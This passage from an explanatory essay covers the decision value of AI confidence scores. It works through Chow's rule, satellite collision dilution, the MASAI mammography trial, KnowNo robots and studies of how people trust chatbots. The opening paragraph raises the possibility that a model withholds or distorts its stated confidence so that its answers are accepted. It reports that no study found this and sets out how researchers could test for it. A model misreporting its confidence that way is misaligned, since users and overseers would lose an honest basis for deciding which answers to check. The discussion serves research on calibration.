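Jain and Perchet's theorem shows what a calibration test would allow, but it uses no data from AI models. Evidence from actual models points to a simpler problem: training for other goals can damage confidence signals. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The Mistral models described earlier showed the same decline after preference training, and the accuracy training in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* often weakened the models' own signals.

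None of these studies found a model that withheld a distinction to get its answers accepted. Two earlier findings are compatible with such withholding. Probes can sometimes separate right answers from wrong ones when a model's stated ratings can't, and verbal confidence follows a model's readiness to commit more closely than its correctness. But both could also arise because training never rewarded accurate ratings. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the questions the same, change only what the model gains when a user accepts its answer, and see whether its stated confidence changes while a probe's estimate does not.

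## Costs, thresholds and the value of an imperfect signal

Even a well-calibrated confidence signal isn't enough to decide what to do with an answer, because the decision also depends on how much harm an undetected error would do and how much time or money a check would take. A 95% chance of being right is high enough for a film recommendation but far too low for a drug dose.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an undetected error costs *C*, and a review costs *r* and always finds the error. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it unchecked costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, while reviewing it always costs *r*. Accepting is cheaper when

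$$(1-p)\,C < r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{r}{C}$$

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1970. If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 0.9, so reviewing a group of answers costs less than leaving them unreviewed when more than one in ten is wrong. The table applies the rule to systems A, B and C, which give the same 1,000 answers with the same 200 errors.

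| Policy | Accepted | Reviewed | Undetected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Follow A | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Follow B | 500 | 500 | 25 | 3,750 |
| Follow C at face value | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |

A's constant score of 80% is below the threshold, so its user reviews everything. Using B reduces the cost of doing so by a quarter. C sorts the answers exactly as B does, but both of its scores are above 90%, so a user who believes them accepts everything, at twice the cost of reviewing everything. A signal that picked out exactly the 200 wrong answers would reduce the cost to 1,000, so B achieves a little under a third of the possible saving.

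Chow's rule gives the right decision whenever the estimated probability falls on the same side of the threshold as the true one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore too strict when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a threshold of 80% leads to the same decision whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. B's user needs to know only that one half of the answers is above 90% and the other half below it.

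### The same signal at different stakes

B is useful only when its two scores lead to different actions, which requires a threshold between 65% and 95%. If a review costs 5, the threshold falls in that range when an error costs between about 14 and 100.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Accept everything | Review everything | Best use of B | Saving from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
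| 25 | 80% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,125 | 1,875 |
| 50 | 90% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 95% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 99% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The saving is largest when an error costs 25, because someone without the signal would then do equally well by accepting everything or reviewing everything. When errors are very cheap or very expensive, the right policy is obvious without the signal. A company could therefore find B valuable for sorting customer emails and worthless for checking contracts, even if B were equally accurate at both.

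### What information is worth

These savings illustrate a general theorem. If information is free and the decision maker interprets it correctly, having it before choosing never raises the expected cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\, \text{cost}(a \mid \text{signal})\Big] \;\le\; \min_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(a)\big]$$

The right side is the lowest average cost the decision maker can get by choosing one action *a* for all cases. The left side is the average cost when they see the signal and choose the best action for each value of it. They could still choose the same action whatever the signal, so the left side can't be higher. It is lower only if some value of the signal makes a different action better.

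If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, the best policy without a signal is to review every answer. Reviewing is still best when B's score is 65%, but when the score is 95%, accepting the answer costs 2.50 on average. Each score appears half the time, so using the scores lowers the average cost per answer from 5 to 3.75.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved the result in a note published posthumously as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

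The theorem compares having a signal with not having it. To compare two signals, suppose a system D gives the same 1,000 answers. It assigns 100% confidence to 300 of them, all of which are correct, and about 71% to the other 700, of which 500 are correct. Its AUROC is 0.69, compared with 0.73 for B. When an error costs 25, the total cost is 3,125 for B and 3,500 for D. When an error costs 50, D still costs 3,500 but B costs 3,750, so choosing the system with the higher AUROC would mean choosing the more costly one.

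The mathematician David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the costs, exactly when you can produce the second from the first by adding noise or discarding detail. Replacing both of B's scores with 80% produces A, so A is never more useful than B. You can't produce B from D or D from B this way, so which of them is more useful depends on the costs.

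### How a signal can make decisions worse

System C's scores are too high, so a decision maker who believes them does not meet the condition of interpreting the information correctly. Someone who knew only the overall success rate of 80% would review everything and pay 5,000. If the same person saw C's scores and believed them, they would accept everything and pay 10,000. Someone who knew from C's record that a score of 99% means a 95% success rate, and a score of 92% means 65%, would pay 3,750, the same as with System B.

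A manager may not know how staff will read the scores. If a fraction *q* of them take C at face value and the rest correct for its record, the average cost is

$$3{,}750\,(1-q) + 10{,}000\,q$$

This exceeds 5,000 when *q* is more than 20%. In that case, the manager should hide the scores and have everything reviewed, unless the scores can be corrected before anyone sees them.

The theorem also fails if getting the information has a cost or changes the situation, as when waiting for a second opinion delays urgent treatment. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted version clearly false for reasons like these, which concern the proof's assumptions. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the result also doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under plausible existing theories of how they should choose. For example, someone who is willing to say only that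 an error rate is between 2% and 7% has an imprecise belief.

### Precaution and permission

A company can use low confidence to trigger an extra check, or high confidence to skip one. Chow's rule applies to both uses in the same way. With B and an error cost of 50, a company that used to accept everything and one that used to review everything should each review the lower-confidence half of its outputs. But if a company is unsure how good the signal is, adding checks and removing them carry very different risks.

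Suppose the signal is as misleading as possible. The company that adds 500 reviews finds no errors in them and wastes 2,500. The company that skips 500 reviews saves 2,500, but all 200 errors are among the answers it didn't check, so it loses 7,500 overall. If an error costs 500 instead of 50, the first company could still lose only 2,500, while the second could lose 97,500.

Skipping checks also requires far more evidence than adding them. With an error cost of 500, the break-even error rate is 1%. Two errors in ten low-confidence answers are already strong evidence that reviewing such answers is worthwhile, because at a 1% error rate, ten answers would include two or more errors less than once in 200 tries. If the true rate were 35%, as in B's weaker half, ten checks would find at least two errors 91% of the time. By contrast, certifying that high-confidence answers have an error rate of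 at most 1% takes 299 of them without a single error. Extra reviews also keep producing evidence about the signal, which is lost when reviews are skipped.

Some philosophers argue that a high probability can't justify certain acts without knowledge. Whether or not they are right, taking a precaution because a score is low differs from treating a high score as permission to act, both in the consequences of a mistake and in the evidence needed. This difference depends on the precaution taking little effort and on existing checks staying in place. If staff used to spot-check answers regardless of score and now look only at those with low scores, they have started treating a high score as permission, perhaps without anyone deciding that they should.

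### Unequal and irreversible errors

The threshold should vary with the cost of an error, which often differs from case to case. Suppose 100 of the 500 answers that B marks 95% concern drug doses, where an error costs 1,000, and the other 400 concern opening hours, where it costs 20. Both kinds of answer are wrong 5% of the time. The threshold is 99.5% for doses and 75% for opening hours, so only the dose answers need review. Reviewing just those gives a total cost of 900, compared with 2,500 for reviewing all 500 answers and 5,400 for accepting them all. The cost of a review can vary too, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this.

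The two possible mistakes in a single case can also have different costs. Suppose a missed disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 5. If the probability of disease is *p*, reporting "healthy" costs 100*p* on average and reporting "ill" costs 10(1 − *p*). The system should report "healthy" when *p* is below 5%, which means more than 95% confidence that the patient is healthy. It should report "ill" when *p* is above 50%, and refer everything in between for review.

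Irreversible errors push the threshold towards 100%. If an AI agent could permanently delete a file that someone needs, at a cost of 5,000, the threshold is 99.9%, and certifying an error rate that low takes 2,995 correct decisions in a row. Reducing the cost of the error is often easier. If the agent instead moves files to a folder from which users can restore them, a mistake might cost only 20, and 75% confidence is enough.

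### Reviewers who miss errors or run out of time

Real reviewers miss some errors and occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct answers. The average cost of a review is then

$$r + (1-p)(1-d)\,C + p f\, C$$

and accepting the answer is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{d - r/C}{d + f}$$

With the original costs of 50 and 5, if a reviewer catches 80% of errors and makes 2% of correct answers wrong, the threshold falls from 90% to about 85%. Reviewing everything now costs 7,800 and following B costs 5,825. B's saving rises from 1,250 to 1,975 because it keeps a fallible reviewer away from answers that are mostly right. If the reviewer catches fewer than 10% of errors, no review is worth its cost. A reviewer may also find B's confident errors harder to spot than its other errors, for instance if both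 learned the same outdated fact. The reviewer's overall catch rate would then overstate the benefit of reviewing high-confidence answers.

Reviewers may also have time to check only 300 of the 1,000 answers, which is too few to cover everything below the threshold. A gives every answer the same score, so the company has to pick the 300 at random. They contain about 60 errors, and the total cost is 8,500. With B, the company picks the 300 from the half with lower scores. They then contain about 105 errors, and the total cost falls to 6,250. C gives the same result as B if the company reviews the answers with the lowest scores first. With a fixed number of reviews and equal error costs, only the ranking matters, so C's miscalibration doesn't affect the result.

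When some errors do more harm than others, the ranking should use expected loss, (1 − *p*)*C*, instead of confidence alone, where *p* is the confidence and *C* is the loss from an error. A drug-dose answer marked 95% has an expected loss of 50 if an error would cause a loss of 1,000, while an answer marked 65% has an expected loss of 17.50 if an error would cause a loss of 50.

### Long tasks

An AI agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task, and one undetected mistake can ruin the result. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

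$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

For a 90% chance of success, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a policy that has a 1% chance of bankrupting a company with each use. Even if the policy has the lowest average cost, the company has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 uses.

Independence between errors is a strong assumption. With 99% accuracy per step, 99% of tasks would succeed if all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, but none would if every run contained exactly one error. Developers therefore have to measure success on whole tasks.

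Checking along the way can avoid most of the work lost to errors. Suppose checks catch every error, and when one is found, the agent redoes the work since the last check, with each attempt independent of the others. If the agent checks only at the end, it needs about 273 steps on average to finish correctly. If it checks every ten steps, it needs about 111, though the number of checks rises from about 3 to 11. These step counts are too low if the agent repeats the same mistake each time.

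Small risks add up in the same way for satellites. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman combined the collision probabilities for all the Hubble Space Telescope's recorded close approaches from 2021 to 2024 and got a total of about 1.2%. Because of a problem with the individual probabilities, they warn against concluding that 12 in 1,000 such telescopes would be hit.

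### When a low risk reflects ignorance

Before two objects in orbit pass each other, analysts predict how far apart they will be and how uncertain that prediction is. From these they compute a collision probability, and operators typically move the satellite if it is at least 1 in 10,000. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with standard deviation σ, and is large compared with the objects' combined radius *R*, the probability is roughly

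$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where *d* is the predicted miss distance. For a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 200 metres, this gives:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Collision probability | Move the satellite? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Less than 1 in a million | No |
| 141 m | About 1 in 1,100 | Yes |
| 1 km | About 1 in 20,000 | No |
| 5 km | About 1 in 500,000 | No |

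The collision probability is low when tracking is precise, because the objects will almost certainly miss, and also when tracking is very poor, because the second object could be almost anywhere. Once σ exceeds about 707 metres, even a predicted direct hit has a collision probability below 1 in 10,000, so the rule can never trigger a manoeuvre.

Analysts call this probability dilution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare it to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows that the cars are at opposite ends can be sure they aren't side by side. Someone who knows only that both are in the car park would also think it unlikely that they are side by side, but wouldn't know where in the car park either one is.

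*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that the problem extends beyond satellites. The theorem covers methods that use data to spread probability over the possible values of an unknown quantity, with a finite density at every point. Whatever the true value is, there is some false proposition to which such a method will almost always give a high probability.

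The proof takes a region around the true value so small that it receives very little probability for almost any data. The proposition that the value lies outside this region is false, but it receives nearly all the probability. A commenter on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares this to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle.

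Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that it is in a sense obvious that such propositions exist, which is partly why many statisticians haven't taken the theorem seriously. The theorem matters when the false proposition is one people care about in advance, such as "these satellites will not collide". Martin proves that propositions of roughly this form, which place a value outside a rounded region, are vulnerable to false confidence when the true value is on the region's edge. If two satellites are only just on a collision course, random tracking errors will more often make the predicted miss distance too large than too small, because there is more room outside the collision zone than inside it.

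### Remedies and the Bayesian reply

Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite's predicted position that contains its true position with, say, 95% confidence. Operators would move a satellite whenever its region overlaps another's. If two satellites are going to collide and their regions don't overlap, at least one of them must be outside its region. That happens at most 10% of the time, so the method misses at most 10% of real collision courses, however poor the tracking. By comparison, Morris and colleagues estimate that the usual 1-in-10,000 rule, applied a day ahead, would detect 71% of direct hits by tracked objects for NASA's Terra satellite and 39% for its Fermi telescope.

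Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, keep a graded score and calibrate it so that, for satellites right at the edge of a collision, it gives more than 95% confidence in safety in only 5% of repeated measurements. In one example, the predicted miss distance is 5 units, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the collision radius is 2. The standard calculation gives a collision probability of just under 5%, while their method assigns 22% confidence to a collision. Their guarantee covers statements about ranges of distance, such as "less than 2", but not every proposition.

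These methods detect more collisions because they trigger many more manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues tested a simplified overlap rule on past close approaches of 12 NASA satellites. In cases with diluted probabilities, the usual threshold would have triggered 48 avoidance actions two days ahead, compared with 364 under the overlap rule. Manoeuvres interrupt scientific work, and thrusters can jam. Hejduk and colleagues therefore treat a high collision probability as a reason to act, but don't treat a low diluted one as proof of safety. They also argue that operators already accept the risk from some 95% of dangerous debris, which is too small to track. This argument is weaker, because accepting a risk that operators can't avoid doesn't justify accepting one they can. Whether a manoeuvre is justified depends on its drawbacks and how much risk it removes.

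Bayesians reply that a low probability is correct when the tracking data reveal little, because most pairs of satellites never collide. They can also blame the standard calculation's starting assumption, or prior, which treats every miss distance and direction as equally likely over an infinite plane and so makes a collision almost impossible before any data arrive. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues more generally in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that probabilities based on such supposedly neutral priors tend to be too strong.

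*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a better prior could come from past encounters. Morris and colleagues tried this with Hubble's data and got such a poor fit that they suspected a mistake in their own implementation. Martin responds in *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) that the theorem holds for any prior, so a poor choice of prior can't be the whole explanation.

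Much of this dispute comes from the difference between calibration and the detection rate, which is the share of real collisions that get a score high enough to trigger action. Suppose tracking is so poor that all of 10 million encounters get a collision probability of 1 in 20,000, a constant score like system A's but with much higher stakes, and 500 of them end in collisions. The probability is perfectly calibrated, as Bayesians want, but a rule that requires action only at 1 in 10,000 or higher would miss all 500 collisions, which is the kind of failure their critics fear.

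An AI system's output can be ambiguous in the same way. A diagnostic model may report a 0.1% chance of a rare cancer because a scan shows clear evidence against it, or because the scan was too blurred to use and the estimate is just the disease's frequency in the population. A second scan is unlikely to change the decision if the first was clear, but it could if the first was blurred. Similarly, another radar observation is most useful when the collision probability is low because the tracking is poor. For a satellite tracked with an uncertainty of 1 kilometre, reducing that to 50 metres could raise the probability from 1 in 20,000 to as much as 1 in 50 while there is still time to move the satellite.

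## Evidence from screening, robots and human readers

Breast cancer screening provides a large practical test of the trade-off between reviews and missed errors. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that most mammograms show no sign of cancer and that there are too few radiologists. A signal that showed which mammograms could safely be read only once would save radiologists a lot of time.

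### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested such a signal in Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. A low risk score is in effect high confidence that a scan shows no cancer, and the researchers used it as a reason to skip the second reading.

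The score was used to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan, not to make the diagnosis. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% the trial measured.

The final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The detection rates in the first row of the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

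| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a normal result (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with double reading. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. The trial is good evidence that skipping most second readings did not make screening much worse,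 but it doesn't show that interval cancers became rarer.

The increase in cancers found at screening is better established but harder to interpret. Screening found about 75 extra cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, who had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Counts of advanced cancers and deaths over a longer follow-up would be stronger evidence.

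The triage score alone is also unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, because having fewer people read a scan can't in itself reveal more cancers. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, and radiologists may have looked harder at scans they knew to be high-risk. The trial tested all of this together, so we can credit the triage score mainly with saving work, without a clear increase in missed cancers.

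### Other hospitals

MASAI took place in one country and compared the AI method with double reading. Programmes where one radiologist normally reads each scan have no second reading to save. Scores could also be higher or lower with different X-ray machines or patients, so the same threshold might send far more or far fewer scans to a second reader. When MASAI's final results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

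Studies without random assignment found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while about the same share of women had to return for more tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, and reading workload fell by a third. The Swedish result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Sweden, though other differences between the groups could explain part of the gains.

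A hospital can gather its own evidence by running the software alongside double reading and counting the cancers among scans that would have had only one reader. This takes time because cancers are rare. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year and finds five cancers per 1,000 would have only about 50 cancers a year to study, and the few with low scores matter most.

### Learning when to defer

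MASAI compared every score with fixed cut-offs. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and colleagues described in 2023, instead learns from past cases when a clinician's judgement is likely to be better than the AI's. Suppose that among past scans with middling scores, the AI was right 65% of the time and clinicians 80%, while among scans with very low scores the AI was right 99.6% of the time and clinicians 99.2%. Such a system would refer the first group to a clinician and decide the second by itself. Unlike a rule based only on the AI's confidence, this approach also accounts for clinicians' mistakes.

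The evidence for CoDoC was retrospective. It came from stored cases on which clinicians had already given their opinion, so it can't show how clinicians would perform if the software sent them only the difficult ones. They might take more care, or they might tire. A misleading score is also more serious than in MASAI, because nobody looks at the cases that the software doesn't send to clinicians.

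Prospective studies since then have tested simpler rules, some of which use the score to add a check. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* used an AI score to choose among women whose mammograms had looked normal. Those in the top 6.9% could join a trial that randomly assigned them to an MRI scan or no further imaging. MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss, but it is too expensive and trained staff are too scarce to offer it to everyone. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a hospital serving disadvantaged patients used a free AI model to identify the women most likely to have cancer and give them faster follow-up. In both studies, a woman whose score is too low misses the chance of an MRI or faster follow-up but still gets ordinary care.

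### Robots that ask for help

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" has a problem if there are two bowls on the counter, especially if one is metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a method called KnowNo for such cases. It applies conformal prediction to the robot's possible actions:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
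2. The model picks one of the five by letter, and the program records the probability of each letter.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above the cut-off. The researchers set this using 400 labelled scenarios.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from those that remain, and the person stops the robot if none of them is right.

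Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a kitchen robot with a target of 85% correct plans, and on a robot arm that sorted toy food with a target of 75%. They compared it with a simpler rule, which treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options until their total probability reaches a set level. They adjusted that level so that both methods would have the same share of correct plans.

| | KnowNo | Simpler rule | Never asks |
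|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: correct plan | 87% | 87% | 62% |
| Kitchen: task completed | 76% | 75% | 51% |
| Kitchen: asked for help | 67% | 81% | 0% |
| Sorting: correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Sorting: task completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Sorting: asked for help at least once | 92% | 100% | 0% |

Asking for help made both robots much more successful, and KnowNo asked less often than the simpler rule. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes chose the right action and failed to carry it out. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person answers accurately.

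These trials are weaker evidence that the model's confidence picked the right moments to ask. If the kitchen robot had asked at random in 67% of cases and always received the correct plan, its share of correct plans would have been

$$0.67 + 0.33 \times 0.62 \approx 0.87$$

which is the same as KnowNo's. The comparison is a little unfair to KnowNo, because asking did not always lead to a correct plan. If the right action was missing from the options it had kept, the person stopped the robot and the attempt counted as a failure. To judge the signal itself, we would need to know how often the robot was wrong when it acted alone, and the overall success rates don't reveal that.

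Ren and colleagues replaced the model with GPT-3.5, whose confidence was a poor signal because it tended to favour the last two letters whatever options they stood for. The method still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases. With a cut-off based on labelled examples, the weaker model took up more of people's time but did not cause more wrong plans.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, since each action changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo treats a whole task as one example and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. The cut-off then covers complete sequences of actions. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, calls KnowNo a basic baseline and combines the model's confidence with a check of whether an action is feasible.

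Software agents that browse the web or edit code face the same difficulty with sequences. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 short multi-step scenarios, and labelling 400 software projects would take far longer. A person might also have to study the code for an hour to resolve an agent's uncertainty, whereas they could resolve a robot's by pointing to a bowl.

### What people make of a chatbot's answers

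In the screening and robot studies, a program turned the score into an action. When people use a chatbot, they usually have to judge for themselves how far to trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well they do this. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table compares the two by AUROC:

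| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their likely errors, but most of it did not reach the people reading their explanations. Participants also overestimated how often the answers were right, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may have expected the higher accuracy they were used to. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

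In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People judged an answer less likely to be correct when the phrase expressed less certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The team then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already happened to match, such as an unsure phrase on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a chatbot whose wording was reliable throughout, so people's reactions to one could be stronger or weaker than this estimate suggests.

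Participants given multiple-choice questions also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. Their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's confidence, because they recognised more of the doubtful answers but did not know the right ones. Overall, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time.

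The models in this study are old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that newer ones are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. If a chatbot's wording accurately conveyed this confidence, readers would be overconfident too.

### Different meanings of "confidence"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied labels that a chatbot could display beside its answers. They first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched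 between meanings during the interview.

These differences would affect whether people check an answer. Someone who reads 85% as a 15% chance of error might check an important answer, while someone who reads it as a sign that checks have already been completed would not. One participant described a more useful reading, that confidence shows "how much research I should put in myself".

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

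Each of the experiment's 5,151 participants saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence indicator, such as "85%" or "30%", some with sources, and some with neither. The researchers assigned high and low indicators regardless of whether the answer was right.

Confidence indicators only slightly affected people's first impressions of an answer's accuracy. On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high confidence indicator 3.77 on average and those with a low one 3.62. The difference in ratings between correct and incorrect answers was similarly small. In a separate study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high.

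After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust or their overall impression. This is unsurprising, since someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of whether it is. However, trust fell more among people who had seen a high confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly, but these participants had also started with more trust, so they had more to lose.

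The experiment shows that indicators have a small effect on what people think of an answer they have no reason to act on. The indicators carried no information about which answers were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate signal helps people catch errors. The researchers also note that participants saw only one example and didn't have to make a decision.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

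People may treat a fluent answer as a sign of confidence even without a confidence label. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get an answer from an AI model.

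The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, and a model that got nearly all of them wrong, so that the advice would be wrong. From the second experiment on, they used recorded answers from this model. The results therefore don't measure how often people go wrong in ordinary use. The stronger models the team tested, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest question.

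In some of the experiments, participants in certain groups earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
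| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some of them must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. In experiment 2, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

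People were more careful when money was at stake, but they still answered too often. In experiment 3, those with AI and money at stake declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got the other 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following this advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. Someone who has found that chatbots usually get facts right has some reason to follow one on a question about a film. The experiments show how readily people give up "I don't know" when an answer is available. They don't show that this is a mistake when the advice is usually good, a case the researchers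 say remains untested. The experiments also didn't test whether a low-confidence warning would restore people's caution.

People can also trust advice too little. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to an adviser's, even when they had been told how good each was. They fell furthest short of the best possible use of advice when the adviser was very good. A general warning to trust AI less would therefore reduce overtrust but make this problem worse, so people need help telling which pieces of advice to trust.

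### What the successful uses had in common

The screening programme and the robots differed from the chatbot studies in what happened after the signal appeared:

| Use | What the signal led to | Who could correct an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography in MASAI | A rule set the number of readers | One or two radiologists | 44% less reading, with no clear rise in missed cancers |
| KnowNo's kitchen robot | A rule decided when to ask | A person who knew the right action | 76% of tasks completed, compared with 51% without help |
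| Chatbot wording that matched the model's confidence | Each reader decided | Readers who mostly didn't know the answer | Better estimates of accuracy, but no better answers |
| Confidence indicators on chatbot answers | Participants only gave opinions | Nobody | Slightly different first impressions |

In both successful uses, low-confidence cases went to someone who had information the model lacked. This probably mattered more than how well people understood the signal, since the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study understood hedged wording and still could not improve on the model's answers. A fixed rule also meant that radiologists did not have to work out what the score meant.

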